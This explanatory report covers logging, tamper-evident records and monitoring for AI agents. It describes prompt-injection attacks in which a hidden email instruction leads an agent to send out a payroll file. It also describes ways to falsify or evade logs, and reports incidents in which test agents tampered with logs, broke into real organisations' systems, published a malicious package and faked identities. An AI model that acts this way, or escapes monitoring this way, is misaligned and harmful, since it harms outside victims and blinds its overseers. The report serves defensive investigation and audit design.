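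### The email and the payroll file

A small example shows how the two kinds of record differ. Suppose an employee asks an office agent to summarise her unread mail. One message, which appears to come from a supplier, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to send the latest payroll file to an outside address. The agent opens the file, sends it, and gives the employee her summary.

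| What the mail and access logs record | What a full transcript adds |
|---|---|
| 09:12: a message arrives from the supplier's address, with its subject and no attachment | The full text of the message, including the hidden sentence |
| 14:30: the employee's account opens her mailbox | Her request, which was only for a summary |
| 14:31: her account opens the payroll file | The agent opened the file just after reading the supplier's message, along with any reasoning it wrote |
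| 14:31: her account sends a message to an outside address with the payroll file attached | The agent called the mail tool itself, and nobody approved the call |
| No entry | The summary she received, which did not mention the payroll file |

Anyone who saw only the left-hand column would suspect the employee, since her account opened the file and sent it out. The transcript largely clears her and contains the attacker's wording, which the company can search for in everyone else's mail.

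The mail system may still hold the supplier's message, so the evidence could survive without a transcript. However, nothing in the logs would lead the investigator to pick that message out of a full inbox, and its important sentence is invisible on screen. The ordinary logs are still useful alongside a transcript, because the transcript shows that the mail tool reported success and the mail server's entry is separate evidence that the outgoing message left the organization.

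EchoLeak, a very similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The attack required no action from the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

### What prompts and answers leave out

If the company had kept only what the employee typed and what the agent finally replied, a natural choice for a product that looks like a chatbot, the record would contain a request for a summary and a summary, both genuine and harmless. It would omit the theft, which took place in the steps between them.

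The same gap makes accidents hard to explain. If the transcript had not included the order system's response, the investigator would probably have blamed the wrong refund on the agent misreading a number.

Companies often have good reasons, such as privacy, not to store everything. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests that an organisation that finds full prompts too sensitive to store could keep a redacted copy, or a cryptographic hash with the time, user and model. A copy with names and passwords masked would probably still contain the attacker's sentence. Nobody could recover the text from a hash, but an investigator who already had the exact text could use the hash to confirm that the agent had received it.

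### The fields to record

The Centre's checklist covers most of what an investigator would want in the email case. The table below adds to its items on approval, delegation and the run identifier.

| Field | Question it answers | What it would show in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Which model acted, and under what standing instructions? | The exact model, and whether its system prompt warned it about instructions in emails |
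| Full context | What text did the model have in front of it? | The employee's request and the unread messages, in order |
| Retrieved sources | Which documents did it read, and where did they come from? | The supplier's message, the address that sent it, and the payroll file |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent try to do, and what happened? | The commands to open and send the file, and the mail tool's reply |
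| Approvals | Who agreed to the action, and what did they see first? | No approval |
| Identity and delegation | Who asked, which agent acted, through whose account and with what permission? | The employee, the office agent, her account, and permission to read and send mail |
| Run identifier | Which entries in other systems belong to this task? | The same number in the transcript, the file log and the mail log |

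Each entry also needs an accurate time, which the outside investigators had to estimate for OpenAI's transcripts.

The Centre asks only whether a person approved a tool call. It would be better to record what that person saw as well. If the employee had clicked "yes" on a box that said "Send reply to supplier?" and didn't mention the attachment, her approval would not have covered it.

A run identifier is a unique number that the agent's software creates when a task starts and sends with every call. Each system that receives the number writes it in its own log, so an investigator can search for it instead of matching times and account names by hand. The method fails if any system drops the number, which seems most likely to happen when a task passes from one company to another. The fallback is to save the other company's reference. For example, users who report a problem to OpenAI can include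 the conversation's ID, which the company can use to find its logs.

### From what happened to why

Even with a complete record of the email case, the company would still be unsure what to fix. It could filter incoming mail, restrict the agent's access to files, or ask the developer for a model that is harder to fool. Ezell and colleagues offer a way to sort out the causes of such incidents, based on methods that aviation and other safety-critical industries use to investigate accidents.

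Their framework has three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** are choices by the developer that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it came across.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term is only a label for behaviour, and the framework does not assume that agents think as people do.

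System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead most directly to the incident. Ezell and colleagues accept that one fault may fit two of these categories, and they recommend choosing whichever points to a useful fix.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the malicious message or stop the confidential data from leaving, which is a system factor. The attacker could put text into a mailbox that Copilot could read, which is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a genuine request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two errors probably need different fixes, but nobody could tell which occurred because the public information did not include the activity logs, the model's reasoning or the details of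 Microsoft's defences.

The framework then matches each kind of evidence to the causes it can help identify. User prompts help identify only contextual factors, and documentation and change logs only system factors. The model's reasoning and actions help identify all three kinds of cause, which is another reason to keep a record of the steps between prompt and answer, although written reasoning is only a starting point for investigation.

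#### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what should go into an incident report and what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report can be fairly modest. It would name the exact model and system version, describe the tools, and include a redacted activity log.

An AI audit trail needs to hold much more than ordinary IT logs. It includes the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters, with times and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. Developers should also keep change logs for training data, learning methods and scaffolding. When an agent uses a tool, they should record any errors and the state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Investigators may need to recreate an incident, so developers should have a secure way to give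 outsiders access to the same version of the system.

The paper recommends an initial storage period that a company can extend if an investigation begins, with longer periods for riskier uses such as financial decisions. It cites Anthropic's policy at the time of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage rules. Thirty days can be too short for a slow-moving incident. If OpenAI had kept its internal transcripts for only 30 days, it would have deleted the record of the first use of the message board, on 12 May, more than a month before it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

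Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict limits on who can have such an agreement. They cite an earlier paper by Alan Chan and others, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), on the general trade-off between complete logs, storage costs and privacy.

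The framework is a sensible list of hypotheses and the evidence needed to check them. But its only worked case relies on public information, so the paper does not test whether investigators with the full records would find causes more reliably.

### A common format

Records from different companies are easier to combine if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes naming conventions for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of labelled fields. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, the older conventions defined spans for web requests and database queries but not for running an agent. The newer conventions for generative AI add operations for creating an agent, running it, calling a tool and retrieving documents.

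OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for the agent's ID and version, the conversation's ID, the data source and several of the model's settings. They have separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response. In the examples, the first is "gpt-4" and the second is "gpt-4-0613", which specifies the version. Recording the exact version would have helped the business that logged only "GPT-4o". According to the conventions, the provider named in a record may not be the company whose model produced the response, since some services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

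However, the conventions make recording the messages and the system instructions optional, and someone has to switch it on. With the default settings, the company in the email case would learn which model its agent had used and how much text it had processed, but would have no record of the attacker's sentence. The default is understandable because messages can be long and full of private information, but it may leave a company believing it has an audit trail when it mainly has performance data.

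The fields that the conventions require or recommend for running an agent also don't identify the person it is acting for or record whether anyone approved the action. A company can add its own fields, but another company's software may not recognise them.

The names may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for another software vendor, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, marked them as still in development, and had made no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry says existing software should keep using the older version of the conventions by default, so an investigator may find the same information under different names in different logs.

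### Linking the transcript to the machine

A transcript of every tool call can still omit part of what an agent does. If the agent runs a script, the transcript may contain only the command, while the script starts other programs, opens files and contacts other computers. The operating system can record all of these actions, but it doesn't record the request that led to them.

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to link an agent's messages with activity on the machine where it runs. AgentSight runs on the same machine and uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small, pre-checked programs monitor the core of the operating system. It copies messages between the agent and the model where they are unencrypted. At the same time, it records the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make.

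It then uses three clues to match actions to messages. It checks whether the agent, or a program the agent started, launched the program that performed the action. It also checks whether the action occurred within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response from the model, and whether the response and the action share text, such as a file name. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

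In the main security test, the researchers asked a coding agent to build some software. The software's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read a file listing the computer's user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the sequence a high attack score. Monitoring slowed the agent's work by 0.4% to 4.9%, depending on the task. One staged attack doesn't show how often AgentSight would miss a real one or raise a false alarm.

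An attacker could also avoid being traced by delaying the attack. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to the computer's hourly schedule. An hour later the scheduler runs the script, which gives the attacker control of the machine. AgentSight's clues would not connect the attack to the agent, because the agent did not start the scheduler and an hour is far longer than half a second.

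AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to the activity that follows from it. If the exchange that produced the script has the label 41, the program that the agent starts inherits 41, and so does any file that the program writes. When the scheduler opens the script an hour later, it picks up 41 from the file, and the connection to the attacker gets the same label. A search for 41 finds both the original request and the attack.

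Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on the scheduled attack and on a second case, in which one session left a malicious instruction in a file that a later session read and followed. AgentLoupe linked the cause to the effect both times, and it slowed three ordinary tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. The evidence that AgentSight would fail in these cases is weaker, because Bao and colleagues infer this from AgentSight's design and leave a direct comparison to future work.

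Labels can also spread too far. If every program that opens a labelled file takes on the label and passes it to everything it writes, much of the machine may soon appear to be the agent's work. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping only a cross-reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues accept that the risk remains and have not measured how often the labels are wrong or missing. Even a correct label would show only that a program had used something the agent wrote, not that the agent caused what the program did next.

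Both tools need access to the machine the agent runs on. A company that rents its office agent as an online service could not install either one on the provider's servers. It would have to ask the provider for the records, and would get only what the provider chose to collect and was willing to share.

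## How can a reader of the record tell that it is complete and unaltered?

A company that gets its agent's records from a provider needs to know whether anyone has changed the entries since the software wrote them, and whether the software recorded everything that happened. Cryptography can detect changes quite well, but it cannot by itself reveal events the software never logged, because the log's hash contains no information about them.

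### Who might change a record

Intruders, insiders and the organisation itself may all have reasons to falsify a record. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021), in *SealFS*, note that intruders usually forge log files to hide or fake evidence. An insider such as an administrator may already have permission to write to the log. The AI system is a newer threat to the record. Greenblatt (2026) notes that agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs.

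An intruder who breaks in at noon finds a log that already contains the morning's entries, but the organisation that keeps the log has controlled it since the first entry and may also own the machine that checks it. A method that detects an intruder's tampering may therefore be useless against the organisation.

### A chain of three entries

The basic tool is the hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for signed records of agent runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

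Suppose the retailer's returns agent produces three log entries. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones, which are often 32 bytes long.

| Entry | Text | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks to return a kettle | 0000 | 7c1a |
| 2 | Agent refunds €450 | 7c1a | e05b |
| 3 | Agent closes the case | e05b | 93d4 |

To get the hash for entry 2, the software joins the text of entry 2 to the hash of entry 1 and hashes the result. It does the same for entry 3, using the hash of entry 2. Entry 1 has no previous entry, so the software uses zeros in place of the previous hash.

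If someone changes the refund in entry 2 to €45, a reader who recomputes the hash gets 2f88 instead of e05b, so the entry no longer matches its own hash. If the person also replaces e05b with 2f88 in entry 2, the chain breaks at entry 3 instead, because entry 3 still gives e05b as the previous hash. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain at entry 3.

Anyone can compute the hashes in a plain hash chain, because the method is public and requires no secret. Someone who controls the whole log can therefore change an entry and recompute every hash from there to the end, producing a valid chain with a false history. A plain hash chain reveals tampering only by people who can change part of the log but not the rest.

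### Keys that the machine destroys

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine that keeps a log and that an attacker might one day take over. A trusted machine elsewhere is in contact with it only occasionally. The two machines share a secret key before the log begins, and the logging machine then does three things for each entry:

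1. It uses the current key to compute a code for the latest hash in the chain. Nobody can produce the right code without that key.
2. It hashes the key to make a new key for the next entry.
3. It destroys the old key.

Because nobody can reverse a hash, an attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot use it to work out the key for entry 2. This property is known as forward security. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log. The attacker can delete old entries but cannot write convincing replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time it is in contact with the compromised machine.

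Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that once an attacker takes over a machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. They also acknowledged that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. They added that a machine with a fast and reliable connection should send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. Most AI agents probably have such a connection, since they need one to reach their model.

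Anyone who has the starting key can also forge the entire log. If the retailer runs both machines, the scheme protects the log from an intruder but not from the retailer.

### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

The retailer can limit its own ability to alter the log unnoticed by giving the latest hash to someone else. In the example, 93d4 depends on all three entries, so if the insurer receives it on Tuesday, the retailer cannot change any of them on Wednesday without producing a different hash. The insurer learns nothing about the customer from the hash alone.

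*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a way to control what agents may do. Its software records every decision in a hash chain and lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage. According to the paper, a reader could detect a complete rewrite of the log only by comparing the log with such a copy.

A copy of the log's latest hash protects only the entries that came before it, so the retailer has to send new copies to outside readers regularly. Those readers also need to compare the hashes they receive with each other. Otherwise the retailer could keep two versions of the log, each with a valid chain, and show one to the insurer and the other to a regulator.

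### Finding one entry among a million

Proving that one entry belongs to a chain can take a lot of data, because the log's keeper has to supply a hash for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put the amount at about 800 MB for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million. Their design needed about 3 KB, and their prototype could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core.

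The design uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. Suppose a log has four entries, A to D. To give an inclusion proof for C, the keeper supplies the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The reader hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D, combines the result with the joint hash of A and B, and compares the answer with the root. A match proves that C is in the log.

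Each extra hash in an inclusion proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log of 1,048,576 entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Proving the oldest entry in a chain of the same length would take over a million hashes, or about 34 MB.

The root changes whenever the log grows, so a reader also needs a consistency proof, which shows that the new root covers the same past as the old one. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had three entries, and it now has seven. The keeper supplies five hashes:

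- one for entries 1 and 2 together
- one for entry 3
- one for entry 4
- one for entries 5 and 6 together
- one for entry 7

The auditor rebuilds the old root from the hashes that cover entries 1 to 3, and the new root from the hashes that cover all five. If both match the expected roots, the auditor knows that nobody has changed the first three entries, without having to read them.

These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor and argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will check it.

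Merkle-tree logs already work on a very large scale. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, which let outsiders audit the companies that issue the certificates. The system now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same design to agents' actions.

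### What an intact log can leave out

Suppose an agent sends three emails but its log contains only two. The software has chained and signed both entries and given the latest hash to an outsider. Every check passes, just as it would if the agent had sent only two emails.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if two different histories leave identical records, any rule that uses only those records must give the same verdict on both. So if a company claims that a person approved every email, and the only records come from the agent and the team that runs it, no reliable rule can confirm the claim. The claim is easier to disprove, because one unapproved email is enough, provided the record of approvals is complete.

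In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a coding agent's scaffolding to falsify the record while writing it. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The scaffolding also kept a hash chain of its own record, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffolding for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Nothing in those records was false, and a reader would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

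Careful reading isn't enough to tell whether a record is complete and unaltered. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Untouched records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority vote | 37% | 10% |

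Gemini found the most alterations largely because it tended to flag everything as suspicious. The researchers also made their changes hard to spot, so readers would probably catch more of a clumsy forger's changes.

### A second record

To find missing events, a reader needs a second record that the recorded system cannot change. Dai and colleagues put a separate program between the scaffolding and the model, where it copied every request and reply. They also logged the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They compared this outside record with the scaffolding's own. Anything missing from the scaffolding's record was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or an alteration.

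The comparison detected all 28 falsified runs. It also detected 109 of 115 alterations in records from runs with a different model. The false alarms in that test are hard to interpret because the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 untouched records with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, but one after they added more exceptions.

A later test was cleaner because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records, although it found SWE-agent's missing tool calls in 15 of them. The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. The model found one gap, which the researchers closed by changing one line. Its next 50 attempts all failed.

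Copying messages is not enough to detect changes made before they were copied. In 11 runs, the researchers made a failed software test appear as a pass before the result reached either the model or the record, so the copied messages also contained the false result. The log of programs exposed the change every time because it showed that the test had ended with an error.

#### Separate custody

An outside record is less useful if the organisation under investigation can rewrite it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that anyone reading a log kept within the operator's own systems still has to trust the operator.

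The model's provider may hold a copy suitable for checking the record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's records of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own byte for byte. This check works when the deployer and the provider are different companies. A match would have been much weaker evidence about the July attack, because OpenAI was running its own models. Hugging Face's server logs were more useful in that case because OpenAI did not control them.

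#### Sequence numbers

Numbering the entries is an easier check. If a log contains entries 41, 42 and 44, the reader knows that entry 43 is missing. The software in *aiAuthZ* numbers every row and never deletes one. When it has to erase old content, for example for privacy, it keeps the row's number, decision and hash, so the chain still works.

A reader can use the numbers to detect only entries that disappeared after the software numbered them. An action that never reached the logging software leaves no gap, because the next logged action gets the next number.

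#### Other parties' logs

Zhao works through an invented case that shows how much cross-checking can settle. A firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The reader has the agent's own log, a list of approvals from a separate server, and a delivery log from the mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through. Four emails lead to different findings:

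- For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the approval came first. This email followed the policy.
- For another, the agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm it in the chat window, but the server's complete list contains no approval. This email disproves the firm's claim.
- For a third, the agent's log names no approval, and the firm lost the server's list for that hour while moving its storage. The reader cannot tell whether anyone approved it.
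- The last email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, although the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken chain.

Even the last email does not prove that the agent hid something, because a person may have used the same account. To rule this out, the gateway would have to record which program sent each message. Cross-checking can therefore show that a log is incomplete without showing who is responsible.

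Separate organisations can also hold hashes for one another. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines write each other's latest hashes into their own logs. Maniatis and Baker (2002) developed a similar idea for services that do not trust one another in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*. Someone who rewrote one log would then have to explain why the old hash appeared in the others.

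#### Refusing unlogged actions

Certificate Transparency offers a stronger remedy. According to the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the intention is that browsers will eventually reject any certificate that does not appear in a log. An issuer would then gain nothing by leaving a certificate out, because browsers would not accept it.

An agent's email or payment normally goes through whether or not anyone logs it. A company could change this by making its mail gateway or payment system reject requests that lack a receipt from the log. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes this kind of rule, with a checking system that rejects any action without a signed receipt. The protection covers only actions that must pass through such a system.

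### Tamper-evident logs for agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to protect their logs and make them tamper-evident. But Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They used a language model to examine the frameworks and required it to quote the code behind each verdict. A second model gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen and rated the last as partly meeting the criterion.

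Of several recent proposals to fill the gap, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives the most detailed cost figures. Its recorder chains each action to the previous one, groups every 100 actions into a Merkle tree, and publishes a hash for each group on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. The paper reports a test that tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions and counted how often each layer of protection exposed the change.

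| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash.

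Recording an action took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% took at least 30 milliseconds, because the software was closing a group and preparing its hash for publication. These delays are short compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model, although most of the test data was synthetic.

Publication would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap network built on Ethereum, or nearly $6,900 on Ethereum itself. At one action a second, grouping actions by the hundred would leave up to 100 seconds of recent history unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that the parties don't need a blockchain if they can agree beforehand on someone neutral to hold the hashes. The retailer and its insurer could probably do that when they sign the policy.

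The recorder is not designed to prove that its log is complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log will not show it, though Bindschaedler and colleagues think trusted hardware could make bypassing harder. The recorder also omits the model's chain of thought by design, so its log could not have helped investigators decide whether the agents in July were seeking the test's solutions or its scorer.

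The second, outside record in *Hearsay* can expose omissions, but it takes more storage. It has to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, and in practice it was 2.78 times their size. It also lacks the output of the last tool used in a run, because the agent never sends that result back to the model. For that tool, it shows only whether the program ended with an error.

Other designs rely on receipts. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs a receipt for every call. If the model reports five search results and the receipt shows three, the reader can tell that the model's report is false. The reader still has to trust the software that issues the receipts.

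*Notarized Agents* (2026) has the service that receives an agent's request sign a receipt for it, so a bank would sign the receipt for an agent's payment. The agent's owner can verify each receipt but cannot tell whether the log's operator has withheld any. The paper suggests sending every receipt to several independent logs, since a single honestly run log would reveal a missing receipt. Certificate rules already use a similar safeguard. According to an IETF draft, they often require at least two signatures as proof that a certificate was submitted to a log.

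## How do records help to detect an incident and respond to it?

Even a complete and unaltered record is useful only if a person or a program reads it. A program can read it while the system is running and raise an alert, or investigators can search stored records months later, once they know what to look for. In summer 2026, two AI companies and a government testing body discovered that agents had attacked outsiders between a few days and more than six months earlier.

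### Alerts and searches

An alert may come early enough to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor the company built for its tests of unreleased models. The monitor looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags something, it blocks the action before the agent's tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

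However, somebody has to decide in advance what the monitor should look for. A retrospective search can apply later knowledge to old records, provided they still exist. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, other developers had a reason to check whether their own test agents had done anything similar in earlier months. Such a search comes too late to stop the harm, but it can find victims who don't know anything happened.

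Some reviews happen shortly after a run ends, when a program reads the transcript. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for measuring how common a behaviour is, but it is likely to miss a rare one. A company that reviewed a random 10% of its runs would have a 90% chance of missing a single harmful run.

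Monitors also differ in how much of a run they consider at once. An agent might read a public web page, find a password there and use it to log in to a stranger's server. Reading the page and logging in each look harmless, so a monitor that judges each step separately may flag neither. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has added monitoring of an agent's full sequence of actions. Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher quoted in the article, inferred that OpenAI hadn't done so before, and he thinks such monitoring should be standard.

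A monitor that receives no records raises no alerts, so missing records can look like an absence of incidents. In November 2025, a wrong setting at OpenAI caused the loss of some audit log entries from the platform that other companies' software uses to access its models. According to OpenAI, a second fault had disrupted the monitoring of those logs, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It opened an incident about three months later, on 19 February 2026, after customers noticed the problem.

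### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day, it catches 90 harmful runs, misses 10, and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 daily alerts, or about 8%, are real.

The monitor raises far more false alarms than real ones, even though it wrongly flags only one harmless run in a thousand, because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Catching all 100 harmful runs would barely help, since only about 9% of alerts would be real. To make half the alerts real while still catching 90 harmful runs, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.009%.

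If each alert takes ten minutes to check, 1,090 alerts take about 182 hours, or a day's work for 23 people. They would find nothing wrong in eleven out of twelve alerts, so they may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. Anthropic found a similar problem when it checked the environments in which it trains its models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

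The company therefore needs triage, which means sorting alerts by urgency before anyone studies them. A second automated check could run on the full transcript behind each alert. If it kept 80 of the 90 real alerts and rejected 950 of the 1,000 false ones, people would have 130 alerts to read, and about 62% would be real. However, the two checks together would miss 20 harmful runs a day instead of 10. The company should keep the rejected alerts so it can check a sample and search them again later.

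How sure the company needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Stopping every flagged run would interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs a day, or 0.1% of the total. That is probably acceptable for internal tests, but suspending 1,000 innocent customers a day would not be. A sensible rule might be to pause a test run and save its records on the first alert, but have a person confirm the problem before cutting off a customer.

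Alerts are also easier to judge when related ones are grouped. Alerts that share a stolen credential or an outside address may belong to one incident, and someone who sees them together is less likely to dismiss them. The run identifier and the delegation record make this grouping possible.

Escalation means passing an alert to someone with the authority to act on it. That person also needs to know what the run was supposed to do, and often doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case in which people received alerts but let the tests continue. In September, OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company now also plans to publish reports of misbehaving models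 even before it has fully fixed the problem. One of the first six reports concerned a model that used an exposed access key without permission. OpenAI had discovered the incident on 25 May, almost four months before publication.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Anthropic began a retrospective search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found worrying transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

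In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told that there was no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. In one incident, the fictional company's name matched a real company's web address. The model took credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.

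In another incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic sent notifications to the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package automatically, but the removal did not alert Anthropic to what its model was doing.

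The evidence had therefore been in the transcripts for about three months before anyone looked. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, since a competitor's disclosure prompted the search. Anthropic accepts that live monitoring or a more thorough review of transcripts and network logs could have helped.

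#### The incident that the first search missed

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic (2026) explains in a later assessment that it had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and that the agents missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

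Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others of similar or greater severity.

The base-rate problem is extreme at this scale. With seven harmful runs among 481 million, the monitor in the worked example would catch about six and raise about 481,000 false alarms. Anthropic's first scan flagged a larger share, sending almost 2% of the transcripts to the second stage. One person reading those for ten minutes each would need more than 750 working years, so the company had little choice but to use a model for that stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost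 no other developer could search on this scale.

Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging but is a weak test, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. A harder test would be to plant realistic fake incidents among the transcripts, without telling the people who run the search, and count how many the search finds.

METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the periods in which they occurred. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Its 5 November report on Anthropic was a separate study of AI-assisted research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

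### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It gave the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team in charge of the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines.

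Over the following hours and days, staff searched all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. They found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

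The alert worked even though it wasn't designed for this kind of event. The activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI concedes that purpose-built monitoring of the test could have caught it sooner. The alert concerned only the unusual route the data took, and the transcripts revealed the fake identities.

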